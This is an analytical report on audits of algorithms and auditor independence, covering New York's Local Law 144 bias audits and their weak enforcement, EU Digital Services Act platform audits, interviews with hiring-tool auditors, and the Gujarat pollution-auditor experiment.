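The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors interviewed city officials, tested the complaint line and repeated a compliance review by DCWP, the enforcing agency. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

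The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where DCWP's own review had found one problem, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but had used neither in reaching its decisions.

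The 17 potential violations among 32 companies can't be used as a violation rate for New York, mainly because the 32 names came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. DCWP therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and its review could not have detected an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. In addition, one company can account for several potential violations, and the Comptroller did not establish that any of them was an actual breach.

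Seventeen may also be an undercount. In 86 per cent of the audits they studied, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Some employers may have put the date elsewhere on their websites, but an inspector with a checklist could have spotted an omission like this in minutes, without statistical training.

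The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with complaints about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP had relied on complaints to find violations, and had received very few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's then commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". These are fair explanations for a slow start, but the low number of complaints is little evidence of how many employers were complying. Misrouted calls explain only part of the low number.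 Applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that software assessed them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed and that DCWP had rarely attempted it, according to Timko and Schmidt. DCWP's review of 32 companies suggests that it could at least read published audits without waiting for a complaint. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies to investigate, which requires no special powers.

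In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its dependence on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits every year. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process to find violations in other ways, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals left the main weakness in place, because an agency that relies on complaints will mostly miss employers that keep quiet.

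Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026, after that reply. WilmerHale reports that the agency now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven cases and that Levine's early priorities included algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), published in the city workers' newspaper The Chief, says his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt warn employers that limited enforcement so far does not mean low risk, because the agency could quickly step up enforcement by carrying out the Comptroller's recommendations.

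### Who could fix what

People who call Local Law 144 a failure may be referring to different problems, which need different remedies. The table sorts the main problems by where they arise. Most of the remedies come from Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues.

| Problem | Where it arises | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool | The law | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
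| Audits are scattered, and new ones overwrite old ones | The law | A public register that keeps every version |
| Summaries lack required details | Enforcement | Employers register a complete audit before using the tool |
| Complaints go astray | Enforcement | Clear routing, and reviews that don't depend on complaints |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Statistics | Report how these applicants fared, with bounds on the ratios |
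| Low ratios in tiny groups may be due to chance | Statistics | Report uncertainty and group sizes |
| Auditors invent scores at random | Auditors, and a law that permits it | A minimum standard for test data |
| A tool "passes" with most data missing | Auditors | Published rules for reaching an opinion |

Better enforcement would do little to improve the statistics. Even if DCWP had fined every employer with an incomplete summary, applicants would still have skipped the questions about race and sex, and auditors would still have pooled data from unlike employers because the rules let them. Better auditors would not increase the number of employers audited, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it never hires one.

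A register of audits looks like the cheapest improvement. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have dropped the tool or moved the report, and some may have let the audit lapse. A register would give the agency those 12 names to follow up. Some of the 2024 audits also appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit.

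### Audits that never appeared

Neither group of researchers could count audits that employers commissioned but didn't publish. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors described clients who had done this in interviews for a companion study. They also know of one employer that took its audit down before their search began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't answer their questions. It may have stopped using the tool, though the city's rules would normally have required it to keep the summary online for another six months.

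An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations, at $1,500 a day, could cost at most $547,500, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The federal age discrimination case they cite settled for $365,000, less than their maximum fine. But their argument holds even if settlements are small, because the city was hardly fining anyone, while a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 to start building a case. Federal agencies have since largely abandoned disparate-impact cases, which weakens this motive, but private lawsuits remain possible.

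Even moderate selection of this kind could badly distort the public record. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 20 per cent of those audits and 90 per cent of the rest, the public will see ten audits with a low ratio and 45 without one. The share with a low ratio will appear to be about 18 per cent instead of 50.

More than half of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues found included a low ratio. This suggests either that selection for favorable results was not that strong or that low ratios are extremely common. Many employers were evidently willing to post an unflattering number, at least for a small group. The documents don't show which explanation is right. DCWP could start to find out by asking the 11 firms that produced the published audits for the names of their New York clients, and comparing that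 list with what the clients have posted.

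## What the audits of large online platforms show

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), decides which of the largest online services must be audited and publishes a list of them, whereas New York employers largely decide for themselves whether they need an audit. The list includes platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, such as Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Pornhub. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the provider of each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The provider must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

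A missing audit report is easy to spot, but it may not be due yet. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and names two others, the marketplace Temu and the porn site XNXX, that had published nothing by December 2025. The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company. The auditor has a year from then to finish, and the company has three more months to publish, so neither service was clearly late. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, as a search engine, along with Roblox and Reddit. On the same timetable, the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT until early 2028.

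### Duties, auditors and outcomes

The auditor must reach a conclusion on each of several dozen duties. Some are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. Others concern recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. The company must explain the main factors in the ranking (Article 27) and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). The broadest duties concern the service's "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, which the company must assess every year and reduce (Articles 34 and 35). The audit also covers any codes of conduct the company has signed.

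The company chooses its auditor and checks that the auditor is eligible. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. It counts advice on internal controls as a non-audit service but does not exclude a firm that audits the company's accounts, so the big accounting firms can compete for the work.

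Outsiders cannot always check an auditor's independence. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the first audit of the social network X, the consultancy FTI Consulting declares that its audit team had not worked on any matter for X in the previous twelve months. The Act's restriction on such work applies to the whole firm. FTI also reports checking for conflicts of interest, but readers cannot tell whether another department was working for X.

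For each duty the auditor may choose one of three conclusions:

- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company set itself.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach any of these conclusions with reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so it is close to useless for comparing companies. If an auditor examined 75 duties and the company had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each, the overall opinion would be negative 53 per cent of the time. If that chance were 6 per cent, the overall opinion would be negative 99 per cent of the time.

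### How the auditor chooses methods

The regulation requires both process review and testing. Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. The auditor is also entitled to access the company's data, staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments, far more than a New York auditor can demand.

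The auditor then estimates the audit risk for each duty, dividing it, as accountants do, into inherent, control and detection risk. Suppose a video platform must offer a feed without profiling. The inherent risk is high if engineers change the ranking every week and the platform earns more from the personalised feed. As a control, staff might check before each release that the switch to the unprofiled feed still works. The auditor must test whether staff carry out that check, and must also analyse evidence about the feed itself, such as system logs.

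The auditor then decides whether to test the algorithm, for example by running dummy accounts with the switch on and off. A test is compulsory if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about the company's information or judges a test necessary to reduce the audit risk. According to the regulation's preamble, methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, and it mentions data scraping, simulated environments and adversarial testing. But the binding articles give an auditor who has no doubts more room to skip testing.

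For risk assessments, the auditor must examine how the company identified each risk, whether it did so appropriately, and whether and how it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. BABL AI's criteria for New York do not require this last check. The auditor must also compare the situation before and after the company introduced measures against the risks. An auditor who did all this thoroughly would have to judge the substance of the company's decisions as well as its paperwork.

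### Two rounds of results

Companies published the first round of 19 audit reports in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) notes that the Big Four accounting firms did most of the work. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Among social networks, only X hired a firm outside the Big Four. It used FTI, then switched to the accounting firm BDO the following year.

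About 84 per cent of the overall opinions were negative in the first round and 83 per cent in the second. In the second round, 19 of 23 services had a negative opinion, the porn site Stripchat had a positive one, Snapchat had a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram had none. Conclusions on individual duties improved between the two rounds. The positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent and the negative share fell from 11 to 6 per cent, according to a count by KPMG, which also sells these audits.

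Part of that improvement may come from the way KPMG counted. The shares of positive conclusions, conclusions with comments and negative conclusions add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors issued 72 positive conclusions, 17 with comments and 11 negative one year, and the only change the next year was that they reached no conclusion on six of the 11 failures, the negative share would fall to about 5 per cent. Something like this happened with X, whose measures against systemic risks FTI had called ineffective. BDO gave no conclusion on those measures and no negative conclusion on anything else.

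The second-round results for some of the main duties were as follows, in per cent of the services to which each applied:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main factors in recommendations (27.1) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer recommendations without profiling (38.1) | 77 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
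| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| Protect minors (28.1) | 52 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content (16.5) | 19 | 19 | 43 | 19 |

Auditors judged the notices in the last row much more harshly than the risk assessments. An auditor can compare the time of a report with the time of the reply, and can see whether the reply mentions a right to appeal. Auditors have no such check for whether a company has diligently assessed its effect on elections. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessment partly to the breadth and subjectivity of the duty. The low failure rate for risk assessments is therefore weak evidence of how well the companies carried them out.

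Comparisons between companies can also mislead. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of them of any service in the second. But its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each conclusion to every duty in the article, so a failure on one point could count several times.

### When the Commission is already investigating

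In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on systemic risks and the protection of minors. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. EY said the Commission was investigating these matters and might hold significant contrary evidence that the auditors had not seen. It also said Facebook had cooperated fully.

Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to withhold an opinion because of an open investigation, and thinks such an investigation should count as a reason for doubt, which would require more testing. The auditors have a point, since giving an opinion with reasonable assurance is risky when a regulator may hold documents that contradict it. Still, an auditor with full access to the company can describe what the tests found and withhold only the final conclusion. FTI went further and gave a conclusion on X's risk assessment while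 the Commission was investigating it.

In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers X's second year, BDO declines to conclude on ten duties under investigation and calls its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)". It adds that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. This is confusing because the Commission's rules, which BDO sets out just above, reserve a negative opinion for companies that have failed at least one duty, and BDO had found no failure. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

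BDO looked only at the design of X's procedures for 14 more duties, because X had reported no occasion to use them. One of these duties is to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a network of X's size had no such users in ten months, and FTI mentioned suspensions in its report the year before. BDO does not say in its published opinion whether it looked for cases that X had not reported.

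### Who decides what "frequently" means

The Act contains many vague terms, such as "frequently", "promptly" and "without undue delay", that someone has to define before they can serve as audit criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY usually copied the text of the law and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for answering complaints. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls that threshold surprisingly lenient, and found no case in which EY told Facebook that a definition was inadequate. The contract between EY and Facebook ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". BDO likewise made X responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks.

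An audit done this way mostly establishes whether a company follows its own rules. Holznagel blames the auditors and considers the Commission's regulation sound, but the regulation seems partly responsible, because it directs auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. According to its preamble, auditors should conclude "positive with comments" when a company meets its own benchmark but they have remarks on that benchmark. An auditor who thought seven violations were too many could therefore say so without giving Facebook a negative conclusion.

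The disclosures are still useful. The public did not know that Facebook's limit was seven before the audits, and campaigners or regulators can now argue for lowering it to three.

FTI was more willing to specify a measure. To decide whether X's terms were in clear language, it ran readability tests and concluded that a 12- or 13-year-old with average reading skills could understand them. Another auditor could repeat those tests and dispute the choice of age. FTI was less strict about its own standard of proof. The Commission's regulation defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level, but FTI defined it as comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", saying that no other definition applied.

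### What a positive result on recommender systems means

In the first round of audits, between 13 and 25 per cent of services failed the duties on recommender systems, depending on the duty. In the second round, none did. The companies may well have improved their explanations, but a positive conclusion covers less than it appears to.

EY compared the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system with the public explanation and found that the main factors matched. This technical test answers the question in Article 27, but it does not establish whether the system promotes dangerous videos to teenagers, which is a question of systemic risk. For systemic risks, EY mostly examined YouTube's procedures and reasoning, such as how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk. EY also states that it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of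 the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar disclaimers in the KPMG and Deloitte reports, and reads them as a surrender.

Even simple tests were limited. To test the duty to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content, EY inspected one submission on Facebook and saw that a confirmation followed. A larger test would submit hundreds of reports in several languages and time the replies. Facebook's feed without profiling is a clearer example of what auditors can miss. Campaign groups had complained that users had to keep choosing this feed because their choice did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. An auditor using a test account for a few days would probably have noticed it, but to report it as a problem, they would also have had to decide that Article 38 requires a lasting choice.

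### The 2026 reports

Some reports from the third round had not been published by 1 December 2026, so it is too early to count outcomes. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors criteria that the company did not write. For example, according to KPMG's summary of the guidelines, asking users to state their own age is not sufficient.

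FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. The case shows that an auditor will fail a paying client twice on a central duty, and that the client can carry on as before unless the Commission acts.

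The public may struggle to use any of these reports. When the European Commission proposed the audit rules, it said publishing the reports would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". But BDO writes that only X, the Commission and the national regulator should use its report. Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents do not establish whether users are safe.

### X's audits and the Commission's decision

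On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. The decision, summarised in Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), concerned three duties that were in scope for both of X's auditors.

| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design (25.1) | Insufficient controls | No conclusion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceives users |
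| Keep a public archive of advertisements (39) | Complies, but impractical to search | No conclusion | Breach: not transparent enough and unreliable to access |
| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | Not addressed in the summary of findings | No conclusion | Breach: obstacles to access |

FTI and the Commission both found fault with X's design, but for different reasons. FTI objected that X had no established process for finding deceptive features. The Commission objected to one feature, the "verified" mark, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully checking who they were. FTI's summary does not mention that problem, so a reader could not have predicted the Commission's decision from it. The two findings were also not fully independent, because the Commission's investigation was already open when FTI began its audit in March 2024. Chan reported for the Associated Press that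 the investigation had opened about two years before the fine.

The disagreement over advertisements is more troubling for the audit. FTI found that X's archive contained the required information, while the Commission, according to KPMG's account of its decision, found that it lacked essential data. FTI may have missed the gaps, the archive may have changed after August 2024, or the Commission may have read the duty more strictly. The disagreement over access seems to be about interpretation. FTI noticed that the archive was impractical to search but treated this as something to improve, while the Commission treated poor access as a breach.

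FTI's summary covers researchers' requests for data made through regulators, none of which had yet arrived. The Commission's complaint was about public data that researchers should be able to access directly. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes X's procedures for this access as full of obstacles. A tester could have checked these procedures by applying for access and recording what happened.

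The second audit, by BDO, reached no conclusion on ten duties, including those involved in all three breaches the Commission found. It therefore neither supported nor contradicted the Commission's findings.

Three duties at one company are too few to estimate how often auditors are wrong. The Commission also investigates where it already suspects a breach, so its cases tend to make positive audits look less reliable than they are. Re-examining a random sample of the duties that auditors had passed would be a fairer test.

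The European Commission's later fines suggest where auditors could look harder. In July 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Ernicke explains in *Digital Services Act* that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal offers because it relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation. An auditor who asked what the measure left out could have found this flaw from the company's own documents, without testing an algorithm. The Commission's regulation already requires auditors to examine what information a company used to assess its risks.

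## Interviews and experiments on auditor independence

Published audits reveal little about how auditors and clients deal with each other before publication. Some researchers have asked auditors of hiring tools about this. In India, economists changed who chose and paid a group of environmental auditors, and measured whether their reports became more truthful.

### What New York's auditors told researchers

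For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people (16 according to the paper's first version) who worked with Local Law 144 between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations to auditors named in published audits, their own contacts and people other interviewees recommended. Eleven of the 17 carried out bias audits. Most of the others prepared clients for audits, certified audits or worked for hiring platforms.

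Some auditors with published audits declined to take part, and the big consulting firms were not yet doing New York audits. Six of the 17 interviewees came from just three companies, two from each, so two interviewees who agree may be giving one company's view. Some of the researchers had earlier sent the city comments on its draft rules, so they were not neutral. The interviews are good evidence of the problems auditors faced, but not of how common each problem was.

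Auditors had persistent trouble getting data. The law's duties fall on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to release them. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party" and recalled having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others had clients whose nondisclosure agreements with vendors blocked access.

Some clients were "frugal" with data at first but gave full access once the early results indicated a problem. This can bias the audit. If a client sends more records only after a bad ratio, the extra data can correct a result that was bad by chance, but the auditor gets no extra data to detect a biased tool that happened to look fair in the first batch.

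An auditor could do the same thing deliberately. One interviewee said the city's guidance had so little on sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This interviewee and others said they would never do so, but a reader of the published summary could not tell whether an auditor had.

Clients also misunderstood what they could conclude from the data. One had no information on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population has one. Others had not collected data on ethnicity or sex and argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address for their clients, although Local Law 144 does not contain it.

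Interviewees thought the law's definitions made it too easy for employers to decide their tools were not covered. One said the "first hurdle" was a client asking whether an audit was worth the money. The city changed its scoring metric from the average to the median while auditors were preparing, which caused delays and extra work.

### Auditor or adviser?

Interviewees disagreed most sharply about what else an auditor may do for a client. Some only audited, while others also advised clients on how to reduce bias. One argued that working closely with clients on their data practices improved the audit. Two others, apparently from the same company, thought an auditor must not give advice. Their company helped clients prepare for audits, work they considered more lucrative than auditing, and they refused to call themselves auditors.

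An employer that has never recorded applicants' race needs help before anyone can audit its tool properly, but an auditor who gives that help will later be reviewing their own work. The employer could hire one firm to help it prepare and another to audit, though it would then pay both to learn how the tool works.

Other interviewees reported less independent arrangements. Many auditors had worked with their clients before, and some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. While the city was writing its rules, one hiring platform asked it to accept an internal team instead of an outside auditor. Firms that sold audits or auditing software supported independence, which was in their commercial interest.

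Concerns about auditors' practices predate the enforcement of Local Law 144. According to Lam and colleagues, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, found that most auditors did not publish their results or procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The law at least required publication.

Several interviewees thought the law had also led clients to adopt wider safeguards. One said the audits had given each company a single document describing its AI system, which helped staff outside the technical team discuss it. The interviewees may be right, but several of them also sold the wider services.

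### Opinion shopping and audit-washing

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor likely to give a favourable opinion. Lam and colleagues warn that little or nothing stops algorithm auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients. A firm that sets itself strict independence rules risks losing clients to competitors that follow only the legal minimum. BABL AI presents its own audits as more rigorous than the law requires, so it has an interest in making this argument, but auditors do have an incentive to be lenient.

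A client can benefit from shopping around even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors disagree about whether a vendor's risk assessment is "sufficiently rigorous", and each has a 30 per cent chance of passing it. A vendor that sounds out four auditors before hiring one has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one who would pass it (1 − 0.7⁴), and the public would see only the pass. New York employers do not need a pass, so they have more reason to shop for a low price or for an auditor who will accept limited data.

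Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit as cover for a harmful or illegal practice. The German Marshall Fund think-tank paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, because the company can "claim credit without doing the work". US regulators often require companies that have settled privacy cases to obtain outside assessments, which measure a company against its own goals. In one of the paper's examples, Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period.

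Facebook's civil rights audit, by contrast, was severe. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and in their final 89-page report the auditors described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more, but not all, of the recommendations. The German Marshall Fund treats this as a risk of audit-washing too, since nothing obliged Facebook to act. Making the auditors more independent would not have created that obligation.

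### The regress of mistrust

An applicant who distrusts an employer may be willing to trust its auditor, but needs a reason to think the auditor is honest. The auditor can show a certificate, but it is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, calls this the "regress of mistrust". In Lam and colleagues' account of his idea, trust moves from the organisation to its auditor, who is then audited and evaluated in turn.

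Lam and colleagues attribute the regress partly to secrecy, because nobody can tell how well an audit works if its procedures are hidden. They propose publishing the criteria and results. This would help readers notice contradictions in a report, but it would not reveal whether the auditor left out inconvenient records. Someone would have to re-examine whatever the auditor examined, as the economists arranged in India.

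### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards like those people now propose for algorithm audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

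Even so, the factories that reported paying for an audit report had spent about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

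- Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- Central payment: a pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- Repeat checks: engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, at the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
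- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged these errors separately for water and air, then averaged the two. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat checks would score zero.

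Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limits, across eight pollutants.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system thus removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, but some misreporting continued. Under the old system, auditors put 73 per cent of their readings for airborne particles just below the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39 per cent for auditors and 14 per cent for the colleges.

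The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own readings over the two years and found that those from factories in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The old system's certification, rotation and threat of expulsion had not been enough to make these firms report honestly.

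The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories released less water pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which all four economists belong, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants. In the original study, however, the drop in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

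The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it does not show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence of its effect. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Repeat checks would be less effective if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

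They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mainly from lower pollution. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as the colleges starting to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price. The non-profit 3ie, which supported the study, says academic auditors also recheck the work. It attributes the reform partly to unusual political conditions, because the regulator had helped run the study and nearly everyone, including the factories and auditors, agreed that the old system was failing. New York has no such agreement, since DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

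### From smokestacks to software

A repeat check works well for pollution because two people can put the same instrument at the same outlet. An impact ratio is in one way even easier to check, because a second auditor who has the same file and follows the same rules should get exactly the same result, whereas a factory's emissions may change within ten days.

The difficulty comes from the choices auditors make before the calculation. Suppose one auditor uses the résumé software's default cut-off and correctly calculates a ratio of 0.84 for women, while a second uses the cut-off most customers choose and correctly calculates 0.71. If the city paid auditors for agreeing with the repeat check, they would learn to predict the checker's choices, which might not be the best for measuring how the software treats applicants. The city would have to specify the version, period, customers and cut-off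 before it could use accuracy pay.

Governance and risk assessment can't be measured the way pollution can. The city could ask a second auditor to judge the same documents without seeing the first auditor's opinion, but this would measure consistency rather than accuracy, because two auditors trained by the same organisation might agree and both be wrong.

Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that cut off factories' electricity, whereas Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparities. Better incentives for auditors could therefore make New York's published ratios more accurate without making any tool fairer, unless private lawsuits or bad publicity pressured employers.

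The new system also did not lead more factories to submit audits. In the first year, 70 per cent of factories under the new system filed one, against 74 per cent under the old system. In the second year, the figures were 70 per cent under the new system and 64 per cent under the old. Neither difference was statistically significant. This result matters for New York, where the most obvious problem is that so few audits are visible.

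The small number of New York audits would also make repeat checks less effective. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, a team with 15 audits would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one. The 44 New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues found came from 11 auditing firms, or four each on average. A firm with four audits would have only a 59 per cent chance. To raise that to 96 per cent, the city would have to check more than half of the firm's audits.

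A randomised trial in New York would face the same shortage. Researchers would need about 40 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 29 to 5 per cent, and far more to detect a smaller improvement. A state or federal scheme would make such a trial easier.

### Remedies and their costs

Governments have tried some of these remedies elsewhere. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. It also gave the PCAOB, the US accounting oversight board, power to decide who can audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported compulsory rotation of auditors, which Congress did not adopt. In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with credit-rating agencies that clients would have to pay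 for ratings upfront. None of these reforms stopped companies from choosing their own auditor or rating agency.

The table compares six remedies for algorithm audits.

| Remedy | What it would achieve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling other services to the client | Auditors would not judge their own advice or go easy on a client to sell more of it | Clients would have to pay a second firm for advice, and small auditors could lose their best-paid work |
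| Assigned auditors | Clients could not shop for a lenient opinion | Auditors would have to learn unfamiliar products, and the city would have to check who is qualified |
| Pooled fees | Clients could not reward or punish an auditor | Someone would have to set prices, and a price that was too low would encourage superficial work |
| Repeat checks | Auditors would risk exposure if they falsified results | The city would pay for some work twice, and another party would see applicants' personal data |
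| Liability for false assurance | Auditors could lose money by being careless | Fees would rise, and auditors might write narrower opinions or refuse difficult clients |
| Oversight board | Someone could set standards and remove bad auditors | The board would need staff, money and its own protection from industry influence |

A ban on other services is the simplest to write into law, but the auditor would still hope to be hired again next year. The Gujarat results suggest that this hope can matter a great deal. The random draw removed it, but using a new auditor every year would be wasteful for complicated software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where learning about a client is expensive.

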